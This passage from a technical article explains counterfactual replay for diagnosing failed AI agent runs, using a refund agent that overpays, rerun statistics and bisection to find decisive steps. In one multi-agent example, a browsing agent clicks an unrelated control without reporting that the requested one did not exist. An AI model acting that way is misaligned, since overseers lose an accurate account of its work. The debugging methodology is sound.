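An investigator who corrected only the history would attribute less than half of the wrong payments to the error. That would be correct for the narrow question of what the agent does when it has read the right things but the database is still wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this a controlled direct effect. They also warn that a repaired history over a damaged environment is "off-support", meaning the real process would not have produced the combination. In the refund run, the agent's history would show it writing €204 in a note, but the agent would then find €240 there.

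To measure the whole effect, the investigator can branch before the error has spread or correct the history and the environment together. Branching at step 4 is simpler here, because the agent then does its own calculation and writes a note that agrees with it. But if a faulty import had put the wrong price into the database before the run began, branching early wouldn't be enough. Correcting the lookup result at step 2 would leave the wrong price in place for every later lookup, so the investigator would also have to correct the price in the restored copy.

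The opposite experiment changes the environment and leaves out the earlier conversation. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 100 chains of related bugs, 304 bugs in all, from the history of 54 Python projects. In one mode, the agent started each bug from a repository in which the experimenters had correctly fixed the earlier bugs. In another, it started with a fresh conversation from the repository as its own earlier fixes had left it. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the prompt, the agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when starting from the corrected repository and 36.5% when starting from their own.

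The first bug in a chain serves as a check because there are no earlier fixes to inherit. The two success rates were nearly equal there, at 58.6% and 57.1% in the simplest setup, and diverged from the second bug on. Agents starting from corrected repositories succeeded slightly more often as the chain went on, so the later bugs were not harder in themselves.

A third mode kept the agent's conversation as well as its repository. That raised the average only from 36.5% to 36.9%, although GPT-5.5 gained more than four points. Jin and colleagues explain that the damage is already in the code, and a longer conversation can't undo it. In one chain, an agent edited only the two files named in a bug report and left out three supporting changes. A test for a later bug then failed, even though the agent had changed the right file correctly.

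Jin and colleagues call a failure a chain error if the agent fixed the same bug from the corrected repository, and they counted 318 of 663 later failures (48%) as chain errors. A single comparison includes some luck, because an agent that fixes a bug half the time from either repository will sometimes pass in one and fail in the other. Luck seems to have added little, judging by the average success rates. For the second bug in the simplest setup, success fell from 64.3% with the corrected repository to 39.3% without it. That drop accounts for (64.3 − 39.3) / (100 − 39.3) = 41% of the failures, close to the 43% that the chain-error rule gives for that position.

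The corrected repository contains the developers' own fixes, though, and some of the benchmark's tests require details that nobody could infer from the bug reports. An agent working from those fixes can read such details in the code. So the gap between the two modes shows how much worse the agent does when it builds on its own work instead of the official version, and this overstates the effect of its avoidable mistakes. By how much is unknown, but Jin and colleagues think that only a small portion of failures comes from tests of this kind.

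### When the false fact comes up again

A false fact spreads through a run as the agent calculates with it, writes it down and perhaps looks it up again. An investigator who branches the run after the fact first appears has to find every copy in the history and the environment, including the stored policy that a repeated search would return.

Causes are harder to identify when a second, independent source contains the same error. Suppose the customer's ticket at step 1 quotes last year's rule, "late returns get a full refund", and the search at step 4 returns last year's policy. If the investigator replaces only the policy, the agent still overpays in 17 of 20 continuations because it relies on the ticket. If the investigator removes only the quotation, the agent overpays in 18 of 20. Each test alone seems to show that the source it changed was not a cause, but correcting both reduces the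 number to 1 of 20.

The remedy is to test each source alone and then both together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which does this for chat systems with a memory by repairing the user's question, the stored memory, or both. The number of combinations doubles with every added source, so an investigator with five suspected sources should first correct all of them at once. If the agent still fails, there is no need to test smaller combinations to see whether those sources explain the failure.

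### When the substitute gives away the answer

When a replay replaces an outdated policy, the substitute should be the real current document, including its irrelevant paragraphs and usual formatting. If the investigator instead writes a replacement that contains the answer, such as "Late returns lose 15%, so a €240 coat is refunded at €204," the agent would copy the number. The investigator would then blame the old policy even if the real cause was that the agent can't apply a percentage.

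One check is to give the agent a third version of the document, in which the deduction is 10%. An agent that reads and uses the policy will pay €216. If it still pays €204, it is getting that amount from another source, perhaps a hint elsewhere in the prompt. If it still pays €240, the document isn't affecting the payment.

Repair messages have the same weakness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe REFLECT, a 2026 method that inserts a corrective message into a recorded conversation and runs the agent again. It includes one control with a placebo message and another with the message at the wrong step. If a correction works just as well at a step unrelated to the failure, the agent is probably benefiting from the extra advice, and its success is little evidence about the suspected step.

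### When the substitute could never have occurred

A replacement can also be something the real environment could not produce, even if it doesn't help the agent. If an investigator deletes one document from a search that always returns ten, the agent reads nine, but the real search engine would have added the eleventh. A hand-written order record might have a refund date before the purchase date. If the agent reacts to the oddity, the investigator would mistake that reaction for an effect of the missing document or the changed record.

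AgentCheck's test of possible fixes contains a likely example. On the weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3, a wrapper that retries failed calls raised the passes from 3 to 10 out of 10 for both timeouts and refused permissions. AgentCheck changes only one numbered call, so the retry reaches the real tool and succeeds. The result for timeouts is believable, because a retry often does cure a timeout. But a server that has refused permission once will normally refuse it again, so the result for permissions probably comes from a refusal that vanishes on the second try. The retry didn't help with stale data, where the agent passed 4 of 10 scenarios without it and 3 of 10 with it. Differences this small mean little, because the same agent without any fix passed 5 permission scenarios in the main comparison and 3 in this test.

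The safest way to get an observation the agent could have received is to change the environment and let the real tool produce the result. In the refund case, the investigator can replace last year's policy with this year's in the copy from step 4, then run the agent's logged search there. The result will have the right format, the right neighbours in the list and a date that makes sense. The search may also fail to find the new document, perhaps because the new policy calls late returns "out-of-window items". In that case, replacing the file alone could not have produced the result the investigator planned to substitute, and the shop would also have to change the document's wording or its search.

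## How many reruns are needed, and what are they compared with?

The agent may sometimes pay €240 even with this year's policy in place at step 4, and may sometimes pay €204 with last year's. The investigator therefore has to continue the run several times with each version and compare how often the agent fails. The reruns can establish different things depending on which of two similar questions the shop is asking.

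### On average, or in this very run

The shop can ask how often the agent would overpay if it continued from step 4 with the current policy. Fresh continuations from that step are enough to estimate this. The shop can also ask whether the logged refund would have come out at €204. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this second kind of question as being about what would have happened "in this very episode", rather than what usually happens. Answering it also requires the original run's random draws, which picked the model's words and decided which tool calls failed.

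In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) place interventions and counterfactuals on different levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal reasoning. An intervention changes something and produces new outcomes, unrelated to any earlier one. A counterfactual asks how one particular past outcome would have differed.

Failure rates narrow the answer to the second question but don't settle it. Suppose the shop knew for certain that the agent fails 85% of the time with the old policy and 25% with the new one. Of every 100 possible sets of random draws, 85 lead to failure with the old policy and 25 with the new. If all 25 are among the 85, the new policy fixes 60 of the 85 failures, or 71%. But up to 15 of the 25 could be among the 15 sets that succeed with the old policy. Then only 10 of the 85 still fail, and the new policy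 fixes the other 75, or 88%. So the chance that the logged refund would have come out right with the new policy is between 71% and 88%, and no number of ordinary reruns can narrow that range.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, discuss this quantity using Pearl's term, the probability of necessity. If we assume that the change never turns a success into a failure, the quantity has a single value, here 71%. They call assumptions of this kind plausible but untestable. The assumption is reasonable for the refund, though a longer or more confusing new policy could violate it.

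### Reusing the original draws

Even an investigator who has the original random draws needs to know how a draw becomes a choice. Oberst and Sontag give an example in which a change shifts the probabilities of four outcomes from 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. One way to pick an outcome is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into four segments, each as long as its outcome's probability, and see where a random number lands. Suppose the second outcome occurred, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. After the change, the same number lands on the third outcome if the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and on the fourth if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders give each outcome the same probability, so no amount of data can show which one is right.

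Their remedy is the Gumbel-max method, which gives each option its own random number and picks the option with the highest total:

choice = the option v with the largest log pᵥ + gᵥ, where gᵥ = −log(−log uᵥ)

Here uᵥ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the method picks each option with exactly its probability, pᵥ. To simulate what would have happened after a change, one keeps the g values and uses the new probabilities.

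For the refund, treat the payment as one choice between €240 and €204. Say the old policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the new policy 5% and 95%. Here are two invented runs:

| Draws | Policy | Total for €240 | Total for €204 | Agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.3 and 0.5 | Old | −0.11 + 0.3 = 0.19 | −2.30 + 0.5 = −1.80 | €240 |
| g = 0.3 and 0.5 | New | −3.00 + 0.3 = −2.70 | −0.05 + 0.5 = 0.45 | €204 |
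| g = 3.6 and 0.5 | Old | −0.11 + 3.6 = 3.49 | −2.30 + 0.5 = −1.80 | €240 |
| g = 3.6 and 0.5 | New | −3.00 + 3.6 = 0.60 | −0.05 + 0.5 = 0.45 | €240 |

Both runs overpaid with the old policy, but the new one would have rescued only the first.

The method also has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. After a change, the outcome that occurred can be replaced only by one whose probability rose by a larger factor. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two tokens at 60% and 40%. If the model picked the first and a change raises its probability to 70%, the model picks it again. This property fits most people's intuition about what "would have happened" means, but it is an assumption about the mechanism that the data can't confirm.

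Chatzi and colleagues built the method into the samplers of two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They save the state of the random number generator at every token, then regenerate the same noise for the altered text. Reusing the seed isn't enough, because a new request that continues from the middle of a reply would restart the random stream.

Ravfogel and colleagues handle the harder case where only the text is available. For every token in the log, they compute the model's scores for the whole vocabulary, draw a winning total (score plus noise) for the logged token, and then draw lower totals for all the others. This gives one set of draws that could have produced the text, though not necessarily the set that did. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use recovered noise to write improved versions of student essays, multiplying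 the noise by an adjustable factor to control how close the new versions stay to the originals. This is useful for editing, but with any factor other than 1 the output no longer predicts what the model would have written.

An agent's environment can also behave randomly. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a version of counterfactual replay for agents. The language model's noise is available because the agent's own sampler generated it, but the environment's noise has to be inferred using a model of the environment, which can assign high probability to wrong outcomes. Oberst and Sontag show this with simulated sepsis patients. They learned a model of the disease from records that left out blood sugar, then used it to estimate how each patient would have fared under a new treatment policy. For one patient who died, all five counterfactual courses ended in discharge,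 although the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

Even with perfect records, reusing noise word by word can give misleading answers. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, imagine an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. The reused noise favours the token "2", so the agent looks brave even though its first choice was cautious. Pona and colleagues instead label each action by its meaning, such as cautious or bold, and use those labels to infer what the agent would have done. Their method needs only samples from the model, so it could work with a hosted one. On three benchmarks it kept the meaning of actions more consistent than the token-level method did, but its answers depend on the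 choice of labels.

### Why hosted models rarely allow it

Because the provider of a hosted model controls the sampler, users can't save its random state. They also can't recover the sampling noise from a log without the model's scores for the whole vocabulary at every token. A seed is the nearest substitute, but it may have little effect. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports an experiment that sent a provider the same request 50 times with the same seed, asking for a program that describes a simple environment. The first three replies were all different programs. Of the 50 replies, 18 were exactly right, compared with 14 of 25 when the seed varied.

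Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept that exact, run-specific replay may be unavailable for hosted models. Without it, the remaining question for an agent like the shop's is how a change affects runs on average. That is usually the more useful question anyway, because the shop is deciding whether to replace a document that future runs will read.

### Sharing the environment's luck

The shop can still share the random draws it does control, such as which simulated tool calls time out. If a placebo rerun and a changed rerun meet the same timeouts, some of the luck cancels when the investigator subtracts one result from the other. For a pair of outcomes A and B,

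Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

so sharing draws helps only if it makes the two outcomes rise and fall together. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, reaches the same condition for simulations that use paired seeds. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which is about training agents, gives a counterexample to the general claim that sharing draws reduces variance.

How much shared draws can help depends on the failure rates. For failure rates of 85% and 25%, the variance of the difference for one independent pair is 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.315. The best possible pairing lowers it to 0.24, which cuts the reruns needed by about a quarter. For 30% and 25%, the best pairing lowers it from 0.398 to 0.048, which cuts them by almost nine tenths. Shared draws therefore help most when the change makes little difference, which is also when the shop would otherwise need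 the most reruns.

*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) tested reinforcement-learning agents that play a game. The average spread between branches fell from 0.455 to 0.142 when all branches from a state received the same random draws from the game world and only the agents' choices stayed random. But more of a language-model agent's variation may come from its own wording, and giving every branch the same tool failures doesn't change that.

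The random draws in the two runs also have to stay matched after the runs diverge. *Luck Is Not Skill* points to a technique that ties each draw to a named event instead of its place in a stream. The simulator could compute the draw for "first lookup of order 5512" from the seed and that label, so an extra search in one run would not change the lookup's result.

### The placebo rerun and the effect

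The effect of a change is the failure rate without it minus the failure rate with it, from the same branch point:

effect = P(failure | placebo rerun) − P(failure | changed rerun)

The investigator estimates it as f₀/n₀ − f₁/n₁, where f is the number of failures and n the number of reruns in each group.

The changed runs need to be compared with placebo reruns, not with the logged failure, because the logged run is a single result that the shop picked out because it failed. If the agent overpays in only 10% of continuations from step 4 whatever policy it reads, a useless change will look like a success nine times out of ten, and the overpayment rate will appear to drop from 100% in the log to 10%.

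Shah measures effects as a shift from the observed run. This baseline makes sense for redrawing a step, where the question is whether the run could still have gone right at that point. It would be wrong for a replaced document. If placebo reruns fail 80% of the time, comparing them with the failed run in the log shows a 20-point effect even though nobody has changed anything.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) is a system in which several agents work together to rank the rare diseases a patient might have. Its developers reran 624 cases with one agent removed at a time. The removed agents run after the ranking agent and can't affect the ranking, so the results should have stayed the same. But the share of cases with the correct disease ranked first changed by up to 2.40 percentage points, because each rerun called the ranking agent again at temperature 0.3. The largest change, an increase after removing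 an agent called the Narrator, could be misread as evidence that the Narrator lowered accuracy.

A placebo rerun has to go through the same steps as the changed rerun, with the same restored copy, stubs and rule for unmatched calls. The investigator should also replace the old policy with an identical copy, in case the replacement itself changes something. It is also wise to alternate placebo and changed reruns. If the shop makes all the placebo reruns on Monday and the provider updates the model that night, before the changed reruns, the update will look like an effect of the policy.

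### Twenty reruns or five

Suppose the shop makes 20 placebo reruns and 20 changed reruns, and the agent overpays in 17 of the placebo reruns and 5 of the changed ones. The estimated effect is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60, or 60 percentage points. Another 40 reruns would give a somewhat different figure, and a 95% interval gives a range of plausible values for the true effect.

Newcombe's method works well for small groups. It starts with a separate interval for each failure rate p, using Wilson's formula with z = 1.96:

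(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 17 of 20 this gives 0.640 to 0.948, and for 5 of 20 it gives 0.112 to 0.469. The method then combines the distances from each rate to its limits:

lower limit = 0.60 − √((0.85 − 0.640)² + (0.469 − 0.25)²) = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30

upper limit = 0.60 + √((0.948 − 0.85)² + (0.25 − 0.112)²) = 0.60 + 0.17 = 0.77

The old policy probably accounts for between 30 and 77 percentage points of the failure rate, a wide range that is still well above zero.

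With five reruns of each kind, 4 and 1 failures give the same 60-point gap. The separate intervals are now 0.376 to 0.964 and 0.036 to 0.624, and the combined limits are

0.60 − √(0.424² + 0.424²) = 0.00

0.60 + √(0.164² + 0.164²) = 0.83

A drop from four failures to one will probably convince an engineer that there is an effect, but it shouldn't, because the data are just about compatible with no effect.

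To plan the number in advance, the investigator needs a guess at both rates. A standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect is

n per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / (p₀ − p₁)²

| Placebo failures | Changed failures | Gap | Reruns per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 25% | 60 points | 7 |
| 85% | 55% | 30 points | 33 |
| 85% | 65% | 20 points | 70 |
| 85% | 75% | 10 points | 247 |

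The approximation is poor for very small groups, so ten is a safer minimum than seven.

These reruns all describe one refund. More of them would narrow the interval for that refund, but the shop has to replay its other wrong payments to learn how many came from the old policy. Reruns from similar cases also give less information than the same number of independent reruns. Pakhomov and Nijkamp planned a study with 288 branch points and three continuations from each, or 864 continuations for every version of the history. They expect these to give only as much information as 400 to 550 independent ones, because branch points from the same task resemble each other. The study could detect gaps of about 8 to 10 points. An earlier draft of the plan claimed 4 to 5, which they say doesn't follow from their formula.

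### Trying many steps and reporting the best

An investigator who doesn't know where the run went wrong may test a change at each of the twelve steps. If none of the changes matters, each test still has about a 5% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. The chance that at least one of the twelve tests does so is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

When an investigator tests many steps, the biggest gap in failure rate will look substantial even if no step affects the outcome. Suppose half of all reruns fail whatever the investigator changes. With 20 reruns per group, the gap at any one step has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, and the largest of twelve such gaps averages about 26 points. Checking the interval after every few reruns and stopping as soon as it excludes zero inflates results in much the same way.

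One remedy is to widen the intervals. For twelve tests, each interval should have a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/12, or 99.6%, instead of 95%. With z = 2.87 in place of 1.96, the interval for the difference between 17 and 5 failures, each out of 20 reruns, is 15 to 81 points, so a gap that large would still exclude zero. The other remedy is to use the first round only to choose a step, then make new placebo and changed reruns for that step and report only those. This needs fewer reruns when most steps turn out to be irrelevant.

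Shah's tool computes an interval for every step and picks the latest step whose interval excludes zero. Shah doesn't describe a correction for the number of steps, so on a long run the chosen step should be tested with a second round of reruns before anyone acts on the result.

### Failures that seldom recur

If only 2 of 20 placebo reruns fail, even a perfect fix can lower the failure rate by only about 10 points. The formula above gives 71 reruns per group to detect a drop from 10% to zero. The shop may still want to know whether the fix works, because a 10% failure rate on thousands of refunds costs a lot of money.

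Moving the branch point later can make a failure recur often enough to study. In the example with both policies in the shop's folder, about 30% of fresh runs failed, compared with 90% of continuations from after the agent had read the old policy. These continuations all keep the unlucky search, so the result applies only to runs in which that search has already gone wrong.

Dropping the failures that don't recur is riskier. The results then leave out failures that came from bad luck. It can also bias the control. Suppose an investigator makes five placebo reruns and goes ahead only if all five fail. A state with a true failure rate of 70% passes that test 17% of the time, and the control group then has a failure rate of 100%. A change that has no effect will seem to lower the failure rate by 30 percentage points. To avoid this, the investigator needs new placebo reruns after the selection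 to use as the control.

### When a language model judges the outcome

For the refund, the investigator can use a rule to tell whether a rerun failed, by checking whether the customer received €204. For tasks without such a rule, the investigator may ask a language model to judge each run. Shah notes that such a judge adds its own noise, and prefers rules for any result that people will rely on.

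*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, measured variation in the judge's scoring by having it score the same finished runs three times. The success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. Across three complete reruns of the benchmark, the figures were 1.21 and 0.70, so the judge alone caused about as much variation as rerunning everything. These deviations are small because each success rate averages over many tasks. In a comparison of 20 runs with 20, one changed verdict moves the gap in success rate by five points.

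A judge that errs equally often in both groups makes the effect look smaller. If it recognises a share a of the failures and a share b of the successes, then

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

The judge in *Gecko*, working from simulated tool results, recognised 91.3% of successes and 87.5% of failures. Those error rates would shrink a true gap of 60 points in success rate to a measured 47. Error rates that differ between the two sets of runs are worse, because they can produce a gap where none exists. For example, a judge that reads the whole transcript sees which policy the agent had, and may be more likely to accept a wrong sum when the agent followed the document it was given. Showing the judge only the outcome, without the changed item, reduces that risk.

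### Observed, reproduced, changed

ZenML's guide to its replay tool Kitaru recommends three sessions for every comparison. The first is the observed run, the second replays it unchanged, and the third replays it with one change. If the second differs too much from the first, the guide tells developers to stop, because the run depends on something the recording didn't capture. If the two match, developers may attribute any difference in the third session to the change.

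The order is sensible, but one session of each kind is too few for an agent whose model samples its replies. If the agent fails 85% of the time without the change and 25% of the time with it, the rule's pattern of a reproduced failure followed by a success appears in 0.85 × 0.75 = 64% of attempts. If the change does nothing and the agent fails half the time, the same pattern appears in 25% of attempts. When a failure recurs 85% of the time, even a faithful replay will not reproduce it in 15% of attempts, so the rule would sometimes stop a good investigation.

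Replacing the second and third sessions with groups of reruns fixes both problems. The shop can make the placebo reruns first. If the agent overpays in 17 of 20, the shop goes on to the changed reruns and mixes in a few more placebo reruns to check that the model hasn't changed in the meantime. If the agent overpays in only one or two, the shop should check the restored state against the log and try a later branch point before making any changed reruns.

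## How is the decisive point found in a long run?

In the refund run, the investigator suspected the search at step 4 and could test it directly. In a run of 50 steps, the investigator may not know which step to suspect, and testing every step takes many model calls. At 20 continuations per step, the test needs 50 × 20 = 1,000 continuations. If each continuation runs for another 25 steps on average, explaining a single failure takes about 25,000 model calls.

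An investigator who doesn't yet know what to change can start with placebo reruns from several points, which show how good the agent's chances still were at each of them. If 15 of 20 continuations succeed with the first 18 steps held fixed, but only 1 of 20 with the first 19, the run went wrong at step 19. Shen and colleagues, who measured such chances for coding agents, write them as V(hₜ), the probability of success when the agent continues from the history hₜ of the first t steps. The loss at step t is

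Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

A failed run ends with a success chance of zero, so the losses of its steps add up to the agent's chance of success at the start. A negative loss means the step improved the agent's chances.

### Halving the run

Finding a large loss doesn't require a measurement at every step. Suppose the agent succeeds in 70% of runs from the start. The investigator holds the first 25 of the 50 steps fixed and continues from there. If most continuations fail, the run went wrong at step 25 or earlier, and if most succeed, it went wrong later. Each test halves the range that is left. With invented results, a search might look like this:

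| Steps held fixed | Successes, of 20 | The run went wrong at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 2 | Step 25 or earlier |
| 1 to 13 | 14 | Steps 14 to 25 |
| 1 to 19 | 1 | Steps 14 to 19 |
| 1 to 16 | 13 | Steps 17 to 19 |
| 1 to 18 | 15 | Step 19 |

This search used five branch points, and a binary search over 50 steps never needs more than six, because 2⁶ = 64. The 100 continuations from those five points would take about 3,200 model calls.

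The method is called bisection or binary search. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Learning from the Irrecoverable* to train agents that solve problems with tools such as a code interpreter. They look for the first step after which a failed run can't be saved, and count a prefix as recoverable if at least one continuation succeeds. Each task has a total budget of 16 runs, so they make only one to three continuations per branch point.

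Their rule can err in both directions. From a point where the agent has a 20% chance of success, three continuations all fail 0.8³ = 51% of the time, and the search then wrongly turns to the earlier half. Running more continuations makes this error less likely but the opposite error more likely. If the agent keeps a 10% chance after the decisive step, at least one of 20 continuations succeeds 88% of the time, which sends the search to the later half. The two successes in the first row of the table would have done this. With 20 continuations, it is better to compare the success rate with a threshold, such as half the agent's chance at the start. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that rare successes and false negatives can mislead their search. Bisection can't recover from a wrong turn because it never goes back to a discarded half.

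Bisection also assumes that the chance of recovery only falls as the run proceeds. This must be true once the chance reaches zero. If the agent had no chance after step 19, it had none after step 25, because any successful continuation from step 25 would also have been a possible continuation from step 19. But a small chance can grow. Suppose the agent misreads a document at step 8, which cuts its chance to 20%, finds the correct information at step 24, which restores the chance to 70%, and makes a fatal mistake at step 31. A search that first tests step 25 will end at step 31, but one that first tests step 20 will end at step 8 and blame a mistake from which the agent recovered.

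Shen and colleagues found clear recoveries in only 2 of their 47 measured runs, so the assumption seems to hold fairly well for coding agents. But they ran only eight continuations at many of the points, so they would have missed smaller recoveries.

### Why harmless early steps look influential

Shah's tool redraws each step in turn and measures the shift from the logged failure. Redrawing a step also redraws every decision after it, so the step with the largest shift may not be the one to blame.

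With both policies in the shop's folder, redrawing the search at step 4 leads to the wrong payment about 30% of the time, and redrawing step 5 does so 90% of the time. If the investigator redraws the harmless order lookup at step 2, the agent also repeats the search at step 4, so the rate is again about 30%. Steps 1 to 4 therefore all show a shift of about 70 points, although only the search mattered.

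This is why Shah's tool picks the latest step whose interval excludes zero, called the point of commitment. Redrawing any later step does not rescue the run to a measurable degree. In a test on a synthetic three-step run whose outcome was determined by the middle decision, the tool picked that step, and redrawing the third had no significant effect. The rule thus works as intended when one step decides the outcome, but a three-step run is a very easy case.

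On a longer run, the step the rule picks can depend on the number of continuations. Shah calculates the interval for the effect with a bootstrap, which resamples the observed outcomes many times to see how much the rate varies. In the usual version of this method, the interval for 20 continuations excludes zero once four of them succeed. Typically, two succeed from step 5 of the refund, so the rule would usually skip that step. With 200 continuations, about 20 would succeed and the interval would exclude zero. The rule would then pick step 5 or a later one, so more data would move its choice away from the search that brought in the old policy.

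Comparing neighbouring steps avoids this problem. The failure rate is about 60 points higher when the investigator redraws step 5 than when they redraw step 4, and that difference is how much the logged search at step 4 raised the chance of failure. By the same calculation, steps 1 to 3 did not raise it. The two methods can also select different steps. If the agent had a good chance of noticing the document's date at step 6 and missed it, the latest-step rule would select step 6, the last opportunity to save the run, but step 4 could still be the step that raised the chance of failure the most.

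Neither method can divide the blame between two steps that cause a failure only jointly. Suppose each step goes wrong 30% of the time and the run fails only if both do. Redrawing either step while holding the other at its logged error lowers the failure rate by 70 points. These two effects add up to 140 points, but redrawing both steps lowers the rate by only 91. For such cases Shah estimates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A step's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the failure rate over every order in which the investigator could hold the steps at their logged actions. The run fails 9% of the time with neither step held, 30% with one and 100% with both, so a step adds 21 points if held first and 70 if held second, or 45.5 on average. On a synthetic run with two such steps and a third, irrelevant one, the tool estimated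 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. A run of 50 steps has 2⁵⁰ combinations of held steps, so the tool samples orders at random within a fixed budget. In a real run, holding a late step while redrawing an earlier one can produce a history that the agent would hardly ever write, such as a €240 payment after reading the current policy.

### Runs that go wrong gradually

Bisection finds one place where the agent's chance of success falls below the threshold, but the largest loss may be somewhere else. Shen and colleagues therefore scan the whole run before they bisect. They run eight continuations from each saved image. Where the success rate drops by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring images, they keep halving the gap until they reach a single step. They then increase the number of continuations to 32 on each side of the largest drop. In one run, success fell from 9 of 32 to 0 of 32 at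 step 6, when a file search led the agent to the wrong class in the code.

The procedure takes about 276 continuations per run, not counting the extra ones that the study used to check language-model judges. The agent's runs averaged 61 steps, so testing every step with 20 continuations would have taken about 1,220.

Even so, the procedure often misses the exact step. Shen and colleagues treated their measured curves as the truth and simulated the search 20 times on each of the 47 runs. The search found the exact step in 28% of the simulations and came within three steps of it in 47%. Leaving out the final round of extra continuations reduced the number of continuations to 147 per run, but the share of exact hits fell to 16%.

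Noise explains part of this. With 32 continuations on each side, a drop of 30 points has a standard error of about 11 points. Another reason is that most of the failures had no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, no step accounted for as much as half of the total loss. If an agent's chance of success falls from 70% to zero over ten steps, seven points at a time, two searches of the same run will probably end at different steps, and neither answer is better. Liang and colleagues also list gradual failure as a limit of their method, because it looks for one critical step.

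The point of no return is more stable. Shen and colleagues define it as the earliest step from which the agent's chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point they test. Twenty-four failures in a row are enough to show this at one point, because they put the upper limit at about 10%. All 47 runs had such a step, typically six steps after the largest loss, which typically came 28% of the way through the run. An investigator can ignore everything after the point of no return, which in a long run may be most of the log.

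Some of the loss measured late in a run came from agents running out of steps. They had 100 steps per run, so a continuation from step 60 had only 40 left. Shen and colleagues remeasured ten runs, giving every continuation the full 100 steps. The largest loss stayed within three steps of its original position in six runs and moved later in the other four.

### Failures that were likely from the start

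Searching for a decisive step makes sense only if the agent could have succeeded. Shen and colleagues gave their main agent eight attempts at each of 150 tasks. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. They took their failed runs from the 21 tasks on which it succeeded two to six times.

*Before the Fall* builds this comparison into the search. The method looks for a minimal failing prefix, the shortest opening part of a run from which the agent fails clearly more often than it does from the beginning. With a margin Δ, the condition is

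P(failure | prefix) − P(failure | start) ≥ Δ

For the refund agent, reading the old policy raises the failure rate by about 60 percentage points, so with a margin of 30 points the first four steps are a minimal failing prefix. If the agent couldn't calculate percentages, it might fail 95% of the time from the start, and no prefix could raise that by more than five points. No step in the log would then explain the failure, so the shop would have to change the instructions, the tools or the model.

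The experiments used 120 simulated tasks involving calendars, refunds and orders, files and email, and inventory. The agents ran on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, each on a single GPU. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a minimal failing prefix, 5 were failures from the start, and 7 were too unstable under replay to classify. Another 50 failed runs contained a mild fault that the experimenters had planted, such as altered evidence or a wrong argument in a tool call. Of these, 7 had a minimal failing prefix, 20 were failures from the start, and 23 were unstable. The planted fault was therefore rarely the decisive point, and in the 20 runs that were failures from the start, the agent would probably have failed without it. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and stronger models might have fewer failures from the start.

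### Runs with several attempts

Many agents try one plan and write another when it fails. The chance of success may then rise with each new plan, which breaks the assumption behind bisection. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits such runs into trials, each made up of a planning step and the steps that carry out that plan.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of finding the decisive step with a run from Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs. In each run, people marked the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The example run has four trials. In the first, the agents tried to reach a web page by scrolling, and in the second, they used the site's calendar. In that second trial, the agent in charge told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one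 without reporting the problem. Correcting any one of the trials might have saved the run, and even within the second trial it is unclear which of the two agents to blame. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 cases from the collection and found the marked step uncertain in 14, nine of which had several trials.

The system has a language model read the whole log and mark the planning steps, because the phrases that a simpler text search would look for differ from one agent system to another. For each trial, a language model names a suspected step, gives a reason and writes a corrected plan or instruction. The system then replays the run from that step with the correction in place. A run with four trials needs only four branch points, and the continuations can run in parallel.

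The model still picks the suspected step by reading the log. Its corrections rescued only 18% to 28% of failed trials on two sets of tasks, and when one fails to help, the model may have picked the wrong step or written a poor correction. Splitting the run into trials is useful even without the model's guesses, because an investigator can measure the agent's chance of success without corrections at each new plan, then bisect only the trials in which that chance fell.

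### Ranking the steps without replay

Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, predict which steps matter without replaying the run under investigation. Their predictor, BranchPoint-Latent, needs replays only for training. To produce the training data, they removed single events from recorded runs, replayed the rest, and measured how much the outcome and course of the run changed. They then trained a set of decision trees to reproduce the resulting ranking of events from 13 features of the log. These include how many other events an event is connected to, whether messages have to pass through it, and how long its content stays in memory.

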